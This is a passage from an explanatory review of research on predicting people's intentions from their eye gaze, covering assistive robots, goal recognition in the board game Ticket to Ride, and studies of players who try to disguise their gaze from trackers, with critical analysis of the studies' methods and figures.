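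A better program would take recent looks into account, as the support vector machine does when it adds up the time a person spent looking at each ingredient. It could also rely more on the hand as the grasp approaches, because the hand could be heading for several objects at first but is touching the right one by the moment of the grasp.

A look that misleads the program about the current object can help it predict the next step. In the MoGaze recordings, one person took a plate from a shelf and, before reaching the table, looked at the spot where they would put it. Deciding which action each look belongs to is difficult. If a person's hand is closing on a plate while their eyes are on a cup, the program should predict the plate for the current action and perhaps the cup for the next one.

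Half a second of warning is also too short for many kinds of help. Huang and Mutlu's robot needed more than five seconds after a request to grasp a fruit, even when it had guessed correctly and started early. Half a second is more useful for stopping a robot arm or steering it away from someone's hand.

The 1.8-second lead in the sandwich study was longer because the customers were still looking over the ingredients and deciding, and then had to put their choice into words. People who already know what they want and reach for it give less warning.

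### Combining gaze with other signals

A robot can also combine gaze with other evidence. Trick, Koert and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Uncertainty Reduction for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, trained separate classifiers on speech, gestures, gaze and the objects in a kitchen scene. Each classifier gives a probability for every possible intention. The system multiplies these probabilities for each intention and rescales the results to add up to 1.

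Suppose a person wants either a bowl or a cup. The gaze classifier gives the bowl a probability of 0.7, and the speech classifier, limited by background noise, gives it 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the bowl and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the cup. Dividing 0.42 by the sum of the two products, 0.54, gives the bowl a combined probability of about 0.78. If the speech classifier had instead given the cup 0.6, the bowl's combined probability would have been about 0.61.

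In a test with a robot arm that helped prepare food, combining the four signals was more accurate than using any one alone. But as with successive looks, multiplying them overstates confidence if the signals are not independent, and people tend to look at what they are naming. The training data for gaze came from one person who looked at an object while asking for it, and that kind of gaze is easier to interpret than the gaze of someone busy cooking.

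In *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality*, Chan, Crouch and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of using gaze when a person and a robot share a task. Each of 37 students wore a mixed-reality headset and worked with a robot arm to move 15 blocks across a table. If a student looked at a block for 0.8 seconds, the system predicted that they would take it, and the robot chose another one. The headset could also show the robot's next block and drop-off zone in yellow, then in red once the robot was committed to them.

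The researchers tried each feature alone, both together and neither:

| Average errors per trial | Neither | Gaze only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a block the robot had committed to | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Using the same drop-off zone as the robot | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The display, which showed people what the robot would do, cut total errors from 1.76 per trial to 0.53 on its own, and adding gaze cut them to 0.24. The display therefore helped more than using gaze to predict what people would do. All four versions took about three minutes, so neither feature made the work faster. It is unclear why gaze alone halved the drop-off errors, since the system used it only to predict which block a student would take.

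The two features can also interfere with each other. People may look at a yellow block because it has just changed colour, and the system would wrongly infer that they want it. Such a mistake did little harm in this task because the robot moved on to another block.

People who can't use their hands have the most to gain from a robot that responds to gaze, but they may move their eyes differently from someone reaching normally. Belardinelli describes an experiment in which people used a robot arm to spear food from a plate. They sometimes looked at a piece before moving the arm, as in natural reaching, but they also glanced repeatedly between the arm and the food to check the arm's progress. People rarely look at their own hand while reaching, so a program trained on ordinary reaches could misread these glances.

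Some assistive systems therefore require a deliberate signal. Belardinelli reviews one robot arm, attached to the user's own arm, whose users have to look at the right-hand side of an object to show that they want to pick it up.

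## Predicting an opponent's plan in the board game Ticket to Ride

Gaze usually reveals a reach for a cup about half a second before it happens, but many goals take several minutes and many steps. Researchers at the University of Melbourne studied such goals with Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players keep their goals secret. A program that used gaze predicted, on average more than five minutes ahead, which parts of the board a player would claim. Some of that lead comes from the game's slow pace and a generous definition of a correct prediction.

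### Secret tickets and blocked routes

The board is a map of North America with 79 routes, which are stretches of railway that join neighbouring cities. At the start, players draw tickets that each name two cities, such as Dallas and New York. A player who links the two cities with an unbroken path of routes earns the points on the ticket, and one who fails loses the same number of points. Players can't see each other's tickets.

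On each turn, a player can draw cards, claim a route by playing cards, or take more tickets. Only one player can claim a given route, so an opponent who guesses a player's ticket can take a route in the middle of the path and force a long detour. Each player starts with 45 trains to place on the map, and the game ends when someone has fewer than three left.

In Pacherie's terms, the intention to link Dallas and New York is distal, and the intention to claim the next route is proximal. Moves alone are poor evidence of the distal intention, especially early on. Players can claim the routes of a path in any order, and they often spend the opening turns collecting cards, partly to avoid revealing their goals. They make few moves for a program to interpret during those turns, but they are already studying the map.

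Even when a player claims a route, it may belong to several possible paths. *Intention Estimation via Gaze for Robot Guidance in Hierarchical Tasks* describes the same difficulty for robots that guide people through a task. When several larger goals share a step, watching someone take that step doesn't show which goal they have. The paper's proposed solution is also to add gaze to the evidence.

### What people can tell from an opponent's gaze

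Earlier research on gaze in games was mostly about predicting the next few seconds of play. Singh and colleagues mention a neural network that used gaze to predict a player's actions in *Super Mario Bros.* and simple models that predicted which way players would turn in a three-dimensional world.

Kumar, Burch and Mueller (2018) asked people to make the predictions in their checkers study, *Visual Analysis of Eye Gazes to Assist Strategic Planning in Computer Games*. In each of nine pairs, one player saw a live plot of where the opponent was looking and, when the opponent was ready to move, had to name the piece and the square it would go to. These players were right about 69% of the time when the plot showed the board from the opponent's side, and about 78% when the researchers turned it to match the player's own view. With only nine pairs, that difference could easily be luck. It is unclear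 how much the plot helped, because nobody made predictions without it and a checkers position often leaves only a few sensible moves.

In *Evaluating Real-Time Gaze Representations to Infer Intentions in Competitive Turn-Based Strategy Games* (2017), Newn, Velloso and colleagues compared nine ways of displaying a Ticket to Ride player's gaze. The displays included a moving dot, a ring and a heatmap, which colours the places where the player has looked most in the last two seconds. The researchers showed clips of 20 to 60 seconds to 27 people, only two of whom had played the board game, and asked them to mark the routes the player planned to build.

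With the heatmap, 57% of what people marked was correct, and their marks covered 41% of the routes the player went on to build or had seriously considered. The ring gave similar results. The worst display, a shifting polygon around the places the player had recently looked, scored 20% and 8%. But each display appeared in only three clips, and no two displays shared a clip, so the clips may explain some of these differences.

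Predictions made with most of the displays were less accurate late in the game. Newn and colleagues think this was mainly because players had shifted from long-term planning to taking spare routes or blocking their opponent.

The viewers also used clues other than gaze. They had up to ten seconds to study the board before each clip, and many noticed which colour of card the player picked up and matched it to a route of that colour. Because every clip showed gaze, the 2017 study can't separate the effect of gaze from the effect of these other clues. *Looks can be deceiving* (Newn, Allison and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with live games, found that players worked out their opponent's plans better when they could see the opponent's gaze, although people who know that someone is watching their gaze try to disguise it.

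### Turning looks into a prior

Singh and colleagues' program combines a player's gaze with the routes the player has already claimed. It needs no training data, because the researchers chose its formulas and settings by hand. Every player in the test was therefore new to the program.

The first part of the program turns gaze into a probability for each route:

1. Divide the screen into target areas, including one for each route on the map.
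2. Count a visit whenever the player's gaze stays in one area for at least 60 milliseconds. (The researchers call this a fixation, but a visit lasts until the gaze moves to another area, so it can contain several fixations in the usual sense.)
3. Add up the time the player has spent on each route and the number of visits to it. Multiply the number of visits by 60 milliseconds, so that both quantities are in the same unit.
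4. Compute the route's score: log(0.8 × total time + 0.2 × scaled number of visits).
5. Divide each score by the sum of all the scores, so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose a player has looked at one route for 2,000 milliseconds over five visits, and at another for 400 milliseconds over two visits. For the first route, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 300 = 1,660, and its natural logarithm is 7.41. For the second, the sum is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 120 = 344, and its natural logarithm is 5.84. If these are the only two routes, the first gets a probability of 7.41 / 13.25, or 56%, and the second gets 44%.

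The player looked at the first route five times as long as the second, but the probabilities are nearly equal. Without the logarithm, they would be 83% and 17%. The number of visits hardly matters, since the five visits to the first route contribute only 60 of the 1,660.

Singh and colleagues reduced the differences on purpose because people change their plans. With a plain total, a new plan would take a long time to show up against everything the player had looked at before. They also considered giving less weight to older looks but decided against it, because players may stop looking at a route once they have firmly decided to claim it, and their older looks would still be good evidence of that plan.

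A drawback of the flattening is that a single 60-millisecond glance gives a route a score of 4.09, more than half the score of the route that the player studied for two seconds. Many such glances probably have nothing to do with a plan, since the eyes have to cross some routes to reach others. The model's sharpest distinction is between routes the player has looked at and routes they haven't, because the program leaves the second group out of its planning altogether. Much of the benefit of using gaze may come from excluding those routes.

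The program gets the 56% by treating a share of a looking score as a probability. Unlike the probabilities in the tea and toast example, this figure isn't based on earlier recordings, so players may claim such a route much more or much less than 56% of the time.

### Comparing the moves with possible plans

The second part of the program uses plan-based goal recognition, which assumes that people tend to take efficient paths to their goals. A goal is therefore less likely if the person's moves so far would be a detour on the way to it. For each candidate goal, a planning program finds the best plan for reaching it from the start and the best plan that includes the moves the person has already made. The closer the two plans are, the better the goal explains the moves.

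Singh and colleagues give the example of a player who starts from Santa Fe and has claimed the route to Denver. Oklahoma City is now an unlikely destination, because the player could have gone there directly. Seattle, Calgary and Winnipeg all remain plausible, and the moves so far don't make any one of them more likely, because all three are equally far from Denver. If the player has been looking at the route between Helena and Seattle, Seattle becomes the most likely of the three.

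In Ticket to Ride, the program generates four plans for each pair of cities. Two include the routes the player has already claimed, and two ignore those routes. One plan of each kind minimises path length, and the other minimises the number of turns needed to build the path. The program then counts the routes shared between the plans that include the claimed routes and the plans that ignore them.

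If the best plan for Seattle runs through Denver and Helena, it contains three routes, including the one the player claimed. The best plan is then the same as the plan that includes the player's move, so they share all three routes. For Oklahoma City, the best plan is the direct route and the plan that includes the player's move goes through Denver, so they share none. This measure is rather crude. As written, it favours long paths, because a perfect match scores 3 for two three-route plans and 1 for two one-route plans.

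The program multiplies the results of the two parts:

P(intention | moves, gaze) ∝ P(moves | intention) × P(intention | gaze)

The model applies Bayes' rule with a prior based on gaze. It assumes that looks and moves are independent given the player's intention. To make this assumption more reasonable, the model drops looks at a route once the player has claimed it, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that past moves still affect where people look.

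The two routes from before had gaze probabilities of 56% and 44%. If the player's moves fit a plan with the second route three times as well as a plan with the first, the products are 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.14 for the first route and 0.44 × 0.75 = 0.33 for the second. Dividing by their sum, 0.47, gives the second route a probability of about 70%. Without the logarithm, the gaze probabilities would have been 83% and 17%, and the second route would have got only 38%. Because of the flattening, gaze can determine which plan is most probable when the moves fit several about equally well, but seldom when the moves clearly favour a different plan.

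### The test on 20 games

Singh and colleagues tested the program on games between 20 pairs of people recruited at their university. The players sat in separate rooms, and one player in each pair could see a live heatmap of the other's gaze. The program used only the observed player's gaze. That player knew about the eye tracker but not the heatmap, so they had no obvious reason to disguise where they looked. The games lasted 21 minutes on average.

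The researchers compared the full program with a version that used only the moves. Each version kept a list of the routes the player was most likely to claim. The researchers measured precision, the share of listed routes that were correct, and recall, the share of claimed routes that the program had predicted. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

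| Length of the list | Precision, moves only | Precision, moves and gaze | F1, moves only | F1, moves and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 routes | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 5 routes | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 1 route | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

With lists of ten, gaze improved the result in 16 of the 20 games, made no difference in three and made it worse in one. Using gaze did not increase the computing time, which was under a tenth of a second per prediction for both versions.

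A prediction counted as correct if the route was among the program's top ten. The program didn't have to name the player's next route or the two cities on the ticket. Singh and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a player has several routes in mind at once and may not hold the right cards for the most wanted one. That is fair, but the rule makes the task much easier than naming the next move. Ten random routes would include any particular one of the 79 about 13% of the time, and the program updated its list throughout the game, so each route had many chances to appear.

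The 0.71 is also hard to interpret. The paper calls it accuracy in the text but precision in the results table. Precision in the usual sense should normally fall as the list gets longer, because the tenth guess is weaker than the first. This score instead rises from 0.55 with one route to 0.71 with ten, which suggests that the researchers calculated it differently from their definition. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable because both use the same calculation. Gaze improves the score by a wide margin at every list length.

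In an article for The Conversation, the researchers wrote that the program predicted the next move 55% of the time with gaze and 23% without. Those figures are for when the program listed only one route. But in the paper, they wrote that they were not aiming to predict the next move, and a listed route could count as correct even if the player claimed it several turns later.

The inference horizon, the time between a correct prediction and the move itself, averaged 327 seconds with gaze and 233 seconds without. The figure with gaze is about 180 times the 1.8 seconds in the sandwich study, but this comparison overstates the benefit of gaze. In Ticket to Ride, a player may want a route for many turns before having the cards to claim it, so even predictions based on moves alone can come early. Gaze added about a minute and a half. That difference is approximate because the version with gaze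 predicted more routes correctly, so the two averages cover different sets of moves.

### When players block each other

In game 2, the program did better without gaze. Singh and colleagues noticed that the players were trying to block each other, which kept forcing them to change their plans. In games 1, 2 and 3, the moves-only version also made its correct predictions earlier. The researchers attribute this to blocking too, and add that players in these games tended to act almost as soon as they formed an intention, which left little time to detect it from their gaze first.

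Older looks are probably part of the problem. Suppose a player has spent 20 seconds looking at a route on a path that the opponent then blocks, and starts looking at a new route instead. After two seconds, the new route has a gaze probability of 43% and the old one 57% (ignoring the visits). The logarithm narrows the gap quickly but doesn't change the order, so the new route stays behind until the player has looked at it for as long as the old one. Singh and colleagues suggest filtering out older looks or ignoring gaze when it becomes too noisy, but they don't say how a program would detect this.

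The program considers only one kind of distal intention, which is linking a pair of cities. It leaves out blocking an opponent, misleading them about a path, and building the longest continuous railway, which earns extra points. If a player studies a route only to take it from the opponent, the real goal is missing from the program's list, like the hot-water bottle in the kitchen example, so the program can explain the look only as part of a path the player wants to build.

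The test may have contained more blocking than usual, because one player in each pair could see the other's gaze and use it to choose which routes to take. If so, the program might do better in ordinary games. But it might do worse in games between experts, who would probably block more skilfully than students new to the game.

The program also simplifies the game by assuming that the player always holds wild cards, which can stand for any colour. In the real game, most routes need cards of a particular colour, and a player without them has to wait or go another way. Estimating a hidden hand is difficult, and the assumption reduces planning to finding paths on a map. But it discards evidence that the viewers in the 2017 study found useful. If a player repeatedly looks at the blue cards and then at a blue route, the cards help to confirm the plan, but the program can't use that connection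 because it ignores card colour.

### How much the planning adds

The 2018 test compared moves alone with moves and gaze together. It didn't include gaze alone, so it left open whether the planning part was needed. The researchers also scored only individual routes, although they were ultimately interested in the pairs of cities.

*Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* (2020) fills both gaps by testing gaze alone and scoring predictions of distal intentions as well as routes. It also models vision more realistically by counting each look partly towards nearby target areas, with less weight the further away they are. On a crowded map, this may reduce the effect of small tracker errors that place a look on the neighbouring route.

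Adding gaze to the moves improved accuracy by 22% and made predictions possible about 90 seconds earlier. The combined model also predicted both routes and distal intentions better than gaze alone. These results are close to the 2018 results but don't independently confirm them, because the recordings appear to come from the same 20 pairs of players.

A later analysis of these recordings found less benefit from the planning. Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, measured the average probability that each version gave to the routes the player went on to claim. For players behaving naturally, it was 0.20 with moves alone, 0.49 with gaze alone and 0.49 with both, so by this measure the planning part added nothing to gaze.

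They also measured how well each version ranked the true routes above the others, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1. Moves alone scored 0.31, gaze alone 0.40 and both together 0.46, so the planning part did improve the ranking a little.

Gaze therefore accounts for most of the program's success at predicting routes, because people look at what they are about to use. The simple rule in the table-setting study worked for much the same reason. Le and colleagues suggest that gaze is so informative in this game because the map is too complicated to remember. Players have to keep checking the routes they need, and each check gives the program more evidence. Someone working towards a goal they know by heart might look at it much less.

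Planning is still useful in ways that these measures don't capture. A program needs some knowledge of the map to turn a list of routes into a plan and work out that the four separate routes a player looked at form a single path from Santa Fe to Seattle. A program that plans can also explain its predictions by naming the path and the moves that fit it, which is harder for a neural network trained on gaze.

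### Telling a player what the opponent is planning

*Combining Implicit Gaze and AI for Real-Time Intention Projection* (Newn, Singh and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated a software agent that combined gaze with planning to predict players' plans during a game, so that the predictions could be given to the other player. On earlier recordings, the agent's F1 score was 0.57, compared with 0.37 for people who interpreted the gaze display themselves.

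The Melbourne group asked 20 people to play the agent's part to find out how it should describe a plan. The participants watched a recorded game, which they believed was live, with a heatmap, and sent messages to an imaginary teammate. Most of their explanations mentioned gaze. The researchers used these messages to write standard sentences for the agent. In a detailed one, the agent might say that the opponent is building from Washington to New Orleans through Nashville, and give as its reasons that the opponent has claimed part of the path and keeps looking at the rest.

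The group then tried the agent with 30 new pairs. One player in each pair received help in three games, in varying order. The player saw a live heatmap of the opponent's gaze in one game, received a detailed message with reasons every two minutes in another, and received a short message without reasons every minute in the third. The agent made the predictions, but a researcher in another room assembled them into sentences using fixed rules.

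The messages were not clearly better than the heatmap. Players' ratings of usefulness, distraction, preference and overall mental workload did not differ reliably between the three kinds of help, and the agent had no measurable effect on how well they played. In interviews, a third of the players called the heatmap distracting, and a third said the messages took time to work out, mostly because they had to find the named cities on an unfamiliar map. Several liked the short messages best. One player suggested highlighting the predicted path on the board, so that players would not have to search for cities and would see only the agent's conclusion instead of all the opponent's eye movements.

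Some complaints came from weaknesses already seen in the 2018 test. The agent could not warn players that the opponent was about to block them. Players also wanted an alert when an earlier prediction no longer applied, for example because they had blocked the path themselves. Other players found that the agent kept reporting plans on the far side of the map that did not affect their own. To leave those out, it would need to take into account the intentions of the player it was helping as well as the opponent's.

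The assisted players always had either the heatmap or the messages, so the trial can't show whether knowing an opponent's plan is better than playing unaided. Even an accurate prediction helps little if the player lacks the cards to block the path or would do better to spend the turn on their own plan.

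## When people try to hide their goal from the eye tracker

The Ticket to Ride players whose gaze revealed their routes had little reason to disguise it, because nobody had told them that an opponent could see where they looked. Newn and colleagues, who made those recordings for their 2018 study *Looks can be deceiving*, found that players who know their gaze is visible try to hide their plans, with varying success.

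The published accounts differ on who saw whose gaze. According to Singh and colleagues, each pair played an ordinary game and then one in which an "aware" player saw a live heatmap of a "naive" player's gaze. The tracker recorded both players, but they mention only this one display. Le and colleagues later used the naive players' recordings as examples of natural gaze and the aware players' as examples of deceptive gaze. They write that the aware players knew their opponents could see their gaze too, which is hard to reconcile with a one-way display. Newn co-wrote the first account but not the second, so the first is probably more reliable about what was on the screens.

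Whichever account is right, the natural and deceptive recordings come from different people. The "deceivers" may also have had an opponent's heatmap in front of them, which would give them a reason other than deceit to look at odd places.

### Averting, scattering and decoys

Newn and colleagues sorted the players' tricks into eight strategies. Some hide which routes the players want. In gaze averting, players avoid looking at those routes, and in gaze camouflage they look close by and rely on brief glances or the edge of their vision. Others create a false impression, as when players stare at a route they don't want (gaze misdirection) or use decoys. In gaze scattering, players look all over the board. The remaining three are information reduction, risk reduction and obstruction.

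Le and colleagues cite the study as showing that even players who knew about the display could not avoid revealing information through their gaze. But Velloso and Miller (2018) write in *Looks aren't so deceiving* that people could infer an opponent's goals from gaze only if the opponent did not know about the monitoring. Velloso worked on the original study, so he knew it firsthand.

Both statements can be true if the gaze still contains the information but people can't extract it. For example, a player who stares at a decoy for ten seconds may still glance at the real route six times. A human opponent will mostly notice the stare, but a program can also count the glances. Velloso and Miller reported that the players' tricks were less effective against AI systems than against humans.

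In the later test, reported in *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition*, gaze still helped when people tried to deceive the program, but less than when they looked around naturally. The program that combined gaze and moves was 9% more accurate than programs that used only one of them when gaze was deceptive, and 22% more accurate when it was natural.

### A vehicle with several possible destinations

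Le and colleagues wanted a program that accounts for deception, and began with a much simpler game than Ticket to Ride. A player steers a vehicle carrying a VIP across a grid of 10 × 10 or 13 × 13 cells, one step at a time. Each map has three to six possible destinations, only one of which is real. Some maps have walls.

Thirty people played ten maps under each of three conditions, always in the same order:

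1. **Natural gaze and moves.** They simply went to the real goal.
2. **Natural gaze, deceptive moves.** They chose a path that would mislead an observer who didn't know the real goal. They knew there was an eye tracker, but not that anyone would use it to infer their goal.
3. **Deceptive gaze and moves.** They again chose a misleading path, and now also knew that their gaze would be used against them.

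The moves-only program compares the path so far with the shortest path to each goal. A goal's score is e^(−detour), where the detour is the number of extra steps the player has taken if that is the goal. Suppose there are two goals, and the detour is two steps for the first and zero for the second. The scores are 0.135 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 12% and 88%. A player who heads for a bogus goal and turns at the last moment will therefore mislead the program for most of the game.

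The table shows the probability each program gave to the real goal, averaged over every moment of every game. The gaze-only program, from the Ticket to Ride study, gives higher probability to places the player has looked at longer. The "corrected" programs allow for deceptive gaze.

| Average probability of the real goal | Natural gaze and moves | Natural gaze, deceptive moves | Deceptive gaze and moves |
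|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Gaze only | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gaze only, corrected | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gaze and moves | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Gaze and moves, corrected | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Giving every goal the same probability would score 0.33 on a map with three goals and 0.17 on a map with six. The average would be 0.24 if equal numbers of maps had three, four, five and six goals. So the original gaze program probably did no better than guessing when people tried to deceive with their eyes.

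Most of the drop in accuracy came earlier, however. Gaze-only accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.38 when people started taking misleading paths, before they had any reason to disguise their gaze. To steer convincingly towards a false goal, a player has to look at it. Players' gaze therefore accurately reflected what they planned to do next, but that plan was meant to mislead. In Pacherie's terms, their gaze may still have shown the proximal intention while hiding the distal one.

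The correction raised the gaze-only score under deception from 0.24 to 0.33, which is still poor, and lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.43 when people were honest. Combining gaze with moves eliminated that drop, but the combined program was no more accurate than moves alone in the third condition (0.41 against 0.40, within the margin of error).

Oddly, the moves revealed slightly more about the players' goals in the third condition than in the second. Perhaps people plan less deceptive paths when they also have to control their eyes. But half of the maps were different, and by then the players had already practised deceiving on ten maps, so the difference could have another cause.

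### Earlier, though no more accurate

Gaze did help in the first fifth of each game, when the programs that used it gave the real goal a higher probability than those that used only moves, in all three conditions. This makes sense, since players usually look over the map before their path has a clear direction. Le and colleagues also suggest that players who meant to deceive with their eyes often started only once they were used to the task.

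The researchers measured the inference horizon from the moment a program settled on the right goal and stayed with it until the end. They report that the corrected program, which used gaze and moves, did this earlier than a program using moves alone in every condition. The differences were small. The benefit is least certain for deceptive gaze, the condition the correction was made for, where their own statistical table gives a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

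*Eyes on the Game* (2024) found a similar pattern in people playing alongside an autonomous teammate. Gaze was informative sooner, but the record of play became more informative than gaze as the task went on.

### The honesty degree

The correction depends on a number between 0 and 1 that Le and colleagues call the honesty degree. It rests on the idea that deceivers look at false targets for unusually long. One source for this idea is *Aiming to deceive*, in which football penalty takers who were trying to fool the goalkeeper looked at the side they did not shoot to and, according to Le and colleagues, looked there for longer. Le and colleagues also cite an interview study in which liars made more deliberate eye contact than honest people, contrary to the common belief that liars avoid it.

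For a goal that someone has looked at for t milliseconds, the honesty degree is

h(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.05 × (t − 350)))

At 350 milliseconds, the exponent is zero and h is 0.5. At 300 milliseconds, about the length of an average fixation, the exponent is −2.5 and h is 0.92. At 450 milliseconds, the exponent is 5 and h is under 0.01. The change is so abrupt that a look of 300 milliseconds counts as almost certainly honest, while one of 450 milliseconds counts as almost certainly deceptive.

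The gaze-only program uses this number twice:

1. Add up how long and how often the player has looked at each goal.
2. If a goal has a low honesty degree, credit some of the looks at it to the other goals as well. Goals further away on the screen get a larger share, because a deceiver is supposed to be looking away from the real one.
3. Turn the totals into probabilities. This time there is no logarithm to flatten them. The original program used one so that new plans could catch up with old ones, but a deceiver finds the real goal at the start and hides it afterwards, so the earliest looks should be the most reliable.
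4. Multiply each goal's probability by its honesty degree, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Step 2 works well for misdirection, where someone stares at a fake goal across the map. It seems wrong for another strategy that Le and colleagues saw in the same game, in which players looked at places near the real goal but not at the goal itself. Step 2 then gives the real goal one of the smallest shares, because it is close to the suspicious look.

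Treating long looks as evidence against a goal is also open to doubt. They can mean that something is hard to make out, and they signalled a deliberate selection in the dwell-time interfaces and a coming request in the sandwich study.

### One look or all of them

The paper is unclear about what t measures. The 350-millisecond threshold comes from research on single fixations, and Le and colleagues explain the idea in terms of the *average* fixation duration. But in the printed formula, t is the total duration of all fixations on a goal so far.

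If fixation durations are summed, two ordinary fixations of 250 milliseconds add up to 500, which gives an honesty degree of about 0.0006. Any goal that a player has studied properly is therefore marked as dishonest, and it stays marked that way because the total only grows.

Suppose a player has looked at one goal for 1,000 milliseconds in total and at another for 300. Ignoring the number of looks and step 2, the first goal has a probability of 77% and the second 23%. Step 4 multiplies the first by practically zero and the second by 0.92, so the second ends up with almost 100%. Step 2 would shift the probabilities in the same direction. Le and colleagues describe step 4 as making the program less confident when gaze looks deceptive, with probabilities closer to uniform. But in this example, it makes the program almost certain of the goal the player looked at less.

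The results suggest that the program did not behave quite like this. With natural gaze in the navigation game, adding step 4 changed the average probability of the real goal only from 0.42 to 0.43. If players had looked at the real goal more than once or twice, the summed formula should have nearly ruled it out. Either they hardly looked at it, which is possible on such a simple map, or the program used averages. Running both versions on the same recordings would be an easy way to find out.

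Besides finding the real goal, Le and colleagues use honesty degrees to detect whether someone is deceiving. They average the honesty degree over all the goals. After the first two seconds, they also check the distance between the player's gaze and the vehicle, and count anything beyond 150 pixels (about 4 centimetres) as dishonest. The final value is the lower of the average and the result of the distance check.

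The combined value was reliably lower in the third condition than in the other two, and averaged below 0.5 there. The distance seems to be the better clue. It was almost the same in the first two conditions and much larger in the third, so practice is unlikely to explain the increase. But the distance only works as a clue when the person is steering something they would normally watch. Le and colleagues don't report how often the detector would wrongly flag an honest player. Such false alarms matter a great deal if most players are honest, as they do with the Midas touch.

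### Deception in Ticket to Ride

For the second test, Le and colleagues ran the programs on the 40 Ticket to Ride recordings, 20 of naive players and 20 of aware ones. The goals were now the routes that each player went on to claim. The table gives the average probability of these routes and the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Program | Natural gaze: probability | Natural gaze: area | Deceptive gaze: probability | Deceptive gaze: area |
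|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 0.20 | 0.307 | 0.12 | 0.301 |
| Gaze only | 0.49 | 0.396 | 0.42 | 0.307 |
| Gaze and moves | 0.49 | 0.457 | 0.45 | 0.308 |
| Gaze only, corrected | 0.52 | 0.649 | 0.57 | 0.921 |
| Gaze and moves, corrected | 0.54 | 0.740 | 0.59 | 0.949 |

(The probabilities are presumably totals over all the claimed routes. The probabilities of all the targets add up to 1, so no more than two routes could have 0.5 each.)

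How much the deception hurt the original program depends on the measure. The program's average probability score with gaze and moves fell only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.45. But the deception removed almost all the benefit of gaze for ranking, leaving an area of 0.308 compared with 0.301 for moves alone.

The correction helped by both measures. Under deception, it raised the average probability from 0.45 to 0.59, a statistically reliable gain. For natural gaze, the rise from 0.49 to 0.54 could be due to chance, but the correction did no harm. It is unclear whether the corrected program also predicted routes earlier than the original under deception. The paper first reports that it did, then later reports no difference. The statistical table for timing shows a reliable difference, but its figures are identical to those in the table for average probability, so the researchers may have copied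 the wrong numbers into it.

### Better against deceivers than against honest players

A program that infers goals from gaze ranked the right routes much better when people were trying to deceive it (0.949) than when they weren't (0.740). This is the strangest result in the table, and Le and colleagues don't explain it.

A larger share of correct answers among the candidates would raise the area even if the program ranked them no better. But the weakest programs score about 0.30 or 0.31 for both groups. If a useless ranking scores roughly that, the share of correct answers was about the same in both groups and can't explain the difference between them.

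Consistent deception may itself reveal a player's goal. If the aware players stared at decoys and only glanced at the routes they wanted, long looks would mark the decoys almost perfectly, and a program that discounts long looks would rank the real routes near the top. An honest player studies the real routes at length, so the same rule sometimes discounts the right answer.

A less flattering possibility is that the correction improved the ranking by separating routes from cards. The wrong answers included other routes, but also the player's cards and tickets, the cards on offer and the two players' profiles. People need time to read cards, so a rule that discounts long looks would push these areas down the ranking whether anyone was lying or not. That would also explain why the correction improved the ranking so much for honest players. A programmer could make the same distinction simply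 by leaving the cards off the list.

The heatmap might also have raised the score for the "deceptive" group without any deception. If the aware players were watching their opponent's gaze move around the board, they would have looked for a long time at routes they did not plan to claim, and the program would have discounted those looks for the wrong reason.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by scoring only the routes, and by recording the same people with and without a reason to deceive. The 0.949 comes from 20 recordings. The paper's statistical tests compare programs within each group, so they don't show whether the difference between the two groups is reliable. Until someone repeats the test, it is safer to rely on the improvement in average probability.

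### Why gaze helped only in the harder game

When players tried to hide their goal, adding gaze data to their moves did not make predictions of the goal more accurate in the navigation game, but made them much more accurate in Ticket to Ride. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. In the navigation game, the real goal is a single red cell on a grid, and a player can remember where it is after one look. In Ticket to Ride, players have to keep checking the map, even while hiding their goal.

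A competing explanation is that moves are much weaker evidence in Ticket to Ride, so gaze has more room to improve on them. When people behaved naturally, inference from moves alone gave the right answers a probability of 0.62 on the grid but only 0.20 on the railway map.

The deceptive conditions suggest that a lack of room for improvement isn't the full explanation. When players on the grid took misleading paths, the score from moves alone dropped to 0.35 or 0.40, yet adding gaze still did not improve accuracy. The memory explanation covers both cases, and it fits the tea-making study's finding that people handling objects look almost only at what they need. People can avoid looking at something they remember, but if they need to see it in order to act, they lose information by looking away.

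This could be tested directly by shuffling the cells of the grid every few seconds. Players would then have to keep looking for the real goal, and gaze should become as useful as it was in Ticket to Ride.

### Knowing that someone can see

People can change where they look even without an opponent or a secret plan. UBC Psychology's *Have you ever wondered about the communicative power of human eyes?* describes an experiment in which people looked longer at provocative images when they wore sunglasses, apparently because they held back when their eyes were visible. Unlike an eye tracker, other people can also see the head turn, so Foulsham, Gejdosova and Caunt (2019), in *Reading and Misleading*, measured both head and eye movements when people tried to mislead a bystander about what they were attending to.

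For most of the systems covered so far, outright deceit is less of a worry than people changing where they look because they know they are being tracked. Someone who orders a smoothie has no reason to mislead the robot, but they may avoid looking at the most expensive fruit, or at a stain on the waiter, if they know a machine is following their gaze. The recordings used to train a program usually come from people who knew about the tracker but thought nothing depended on where they looked. Users of a product that acts on gaze know that where they look has consequences, so their gaze may no longer match the training data.

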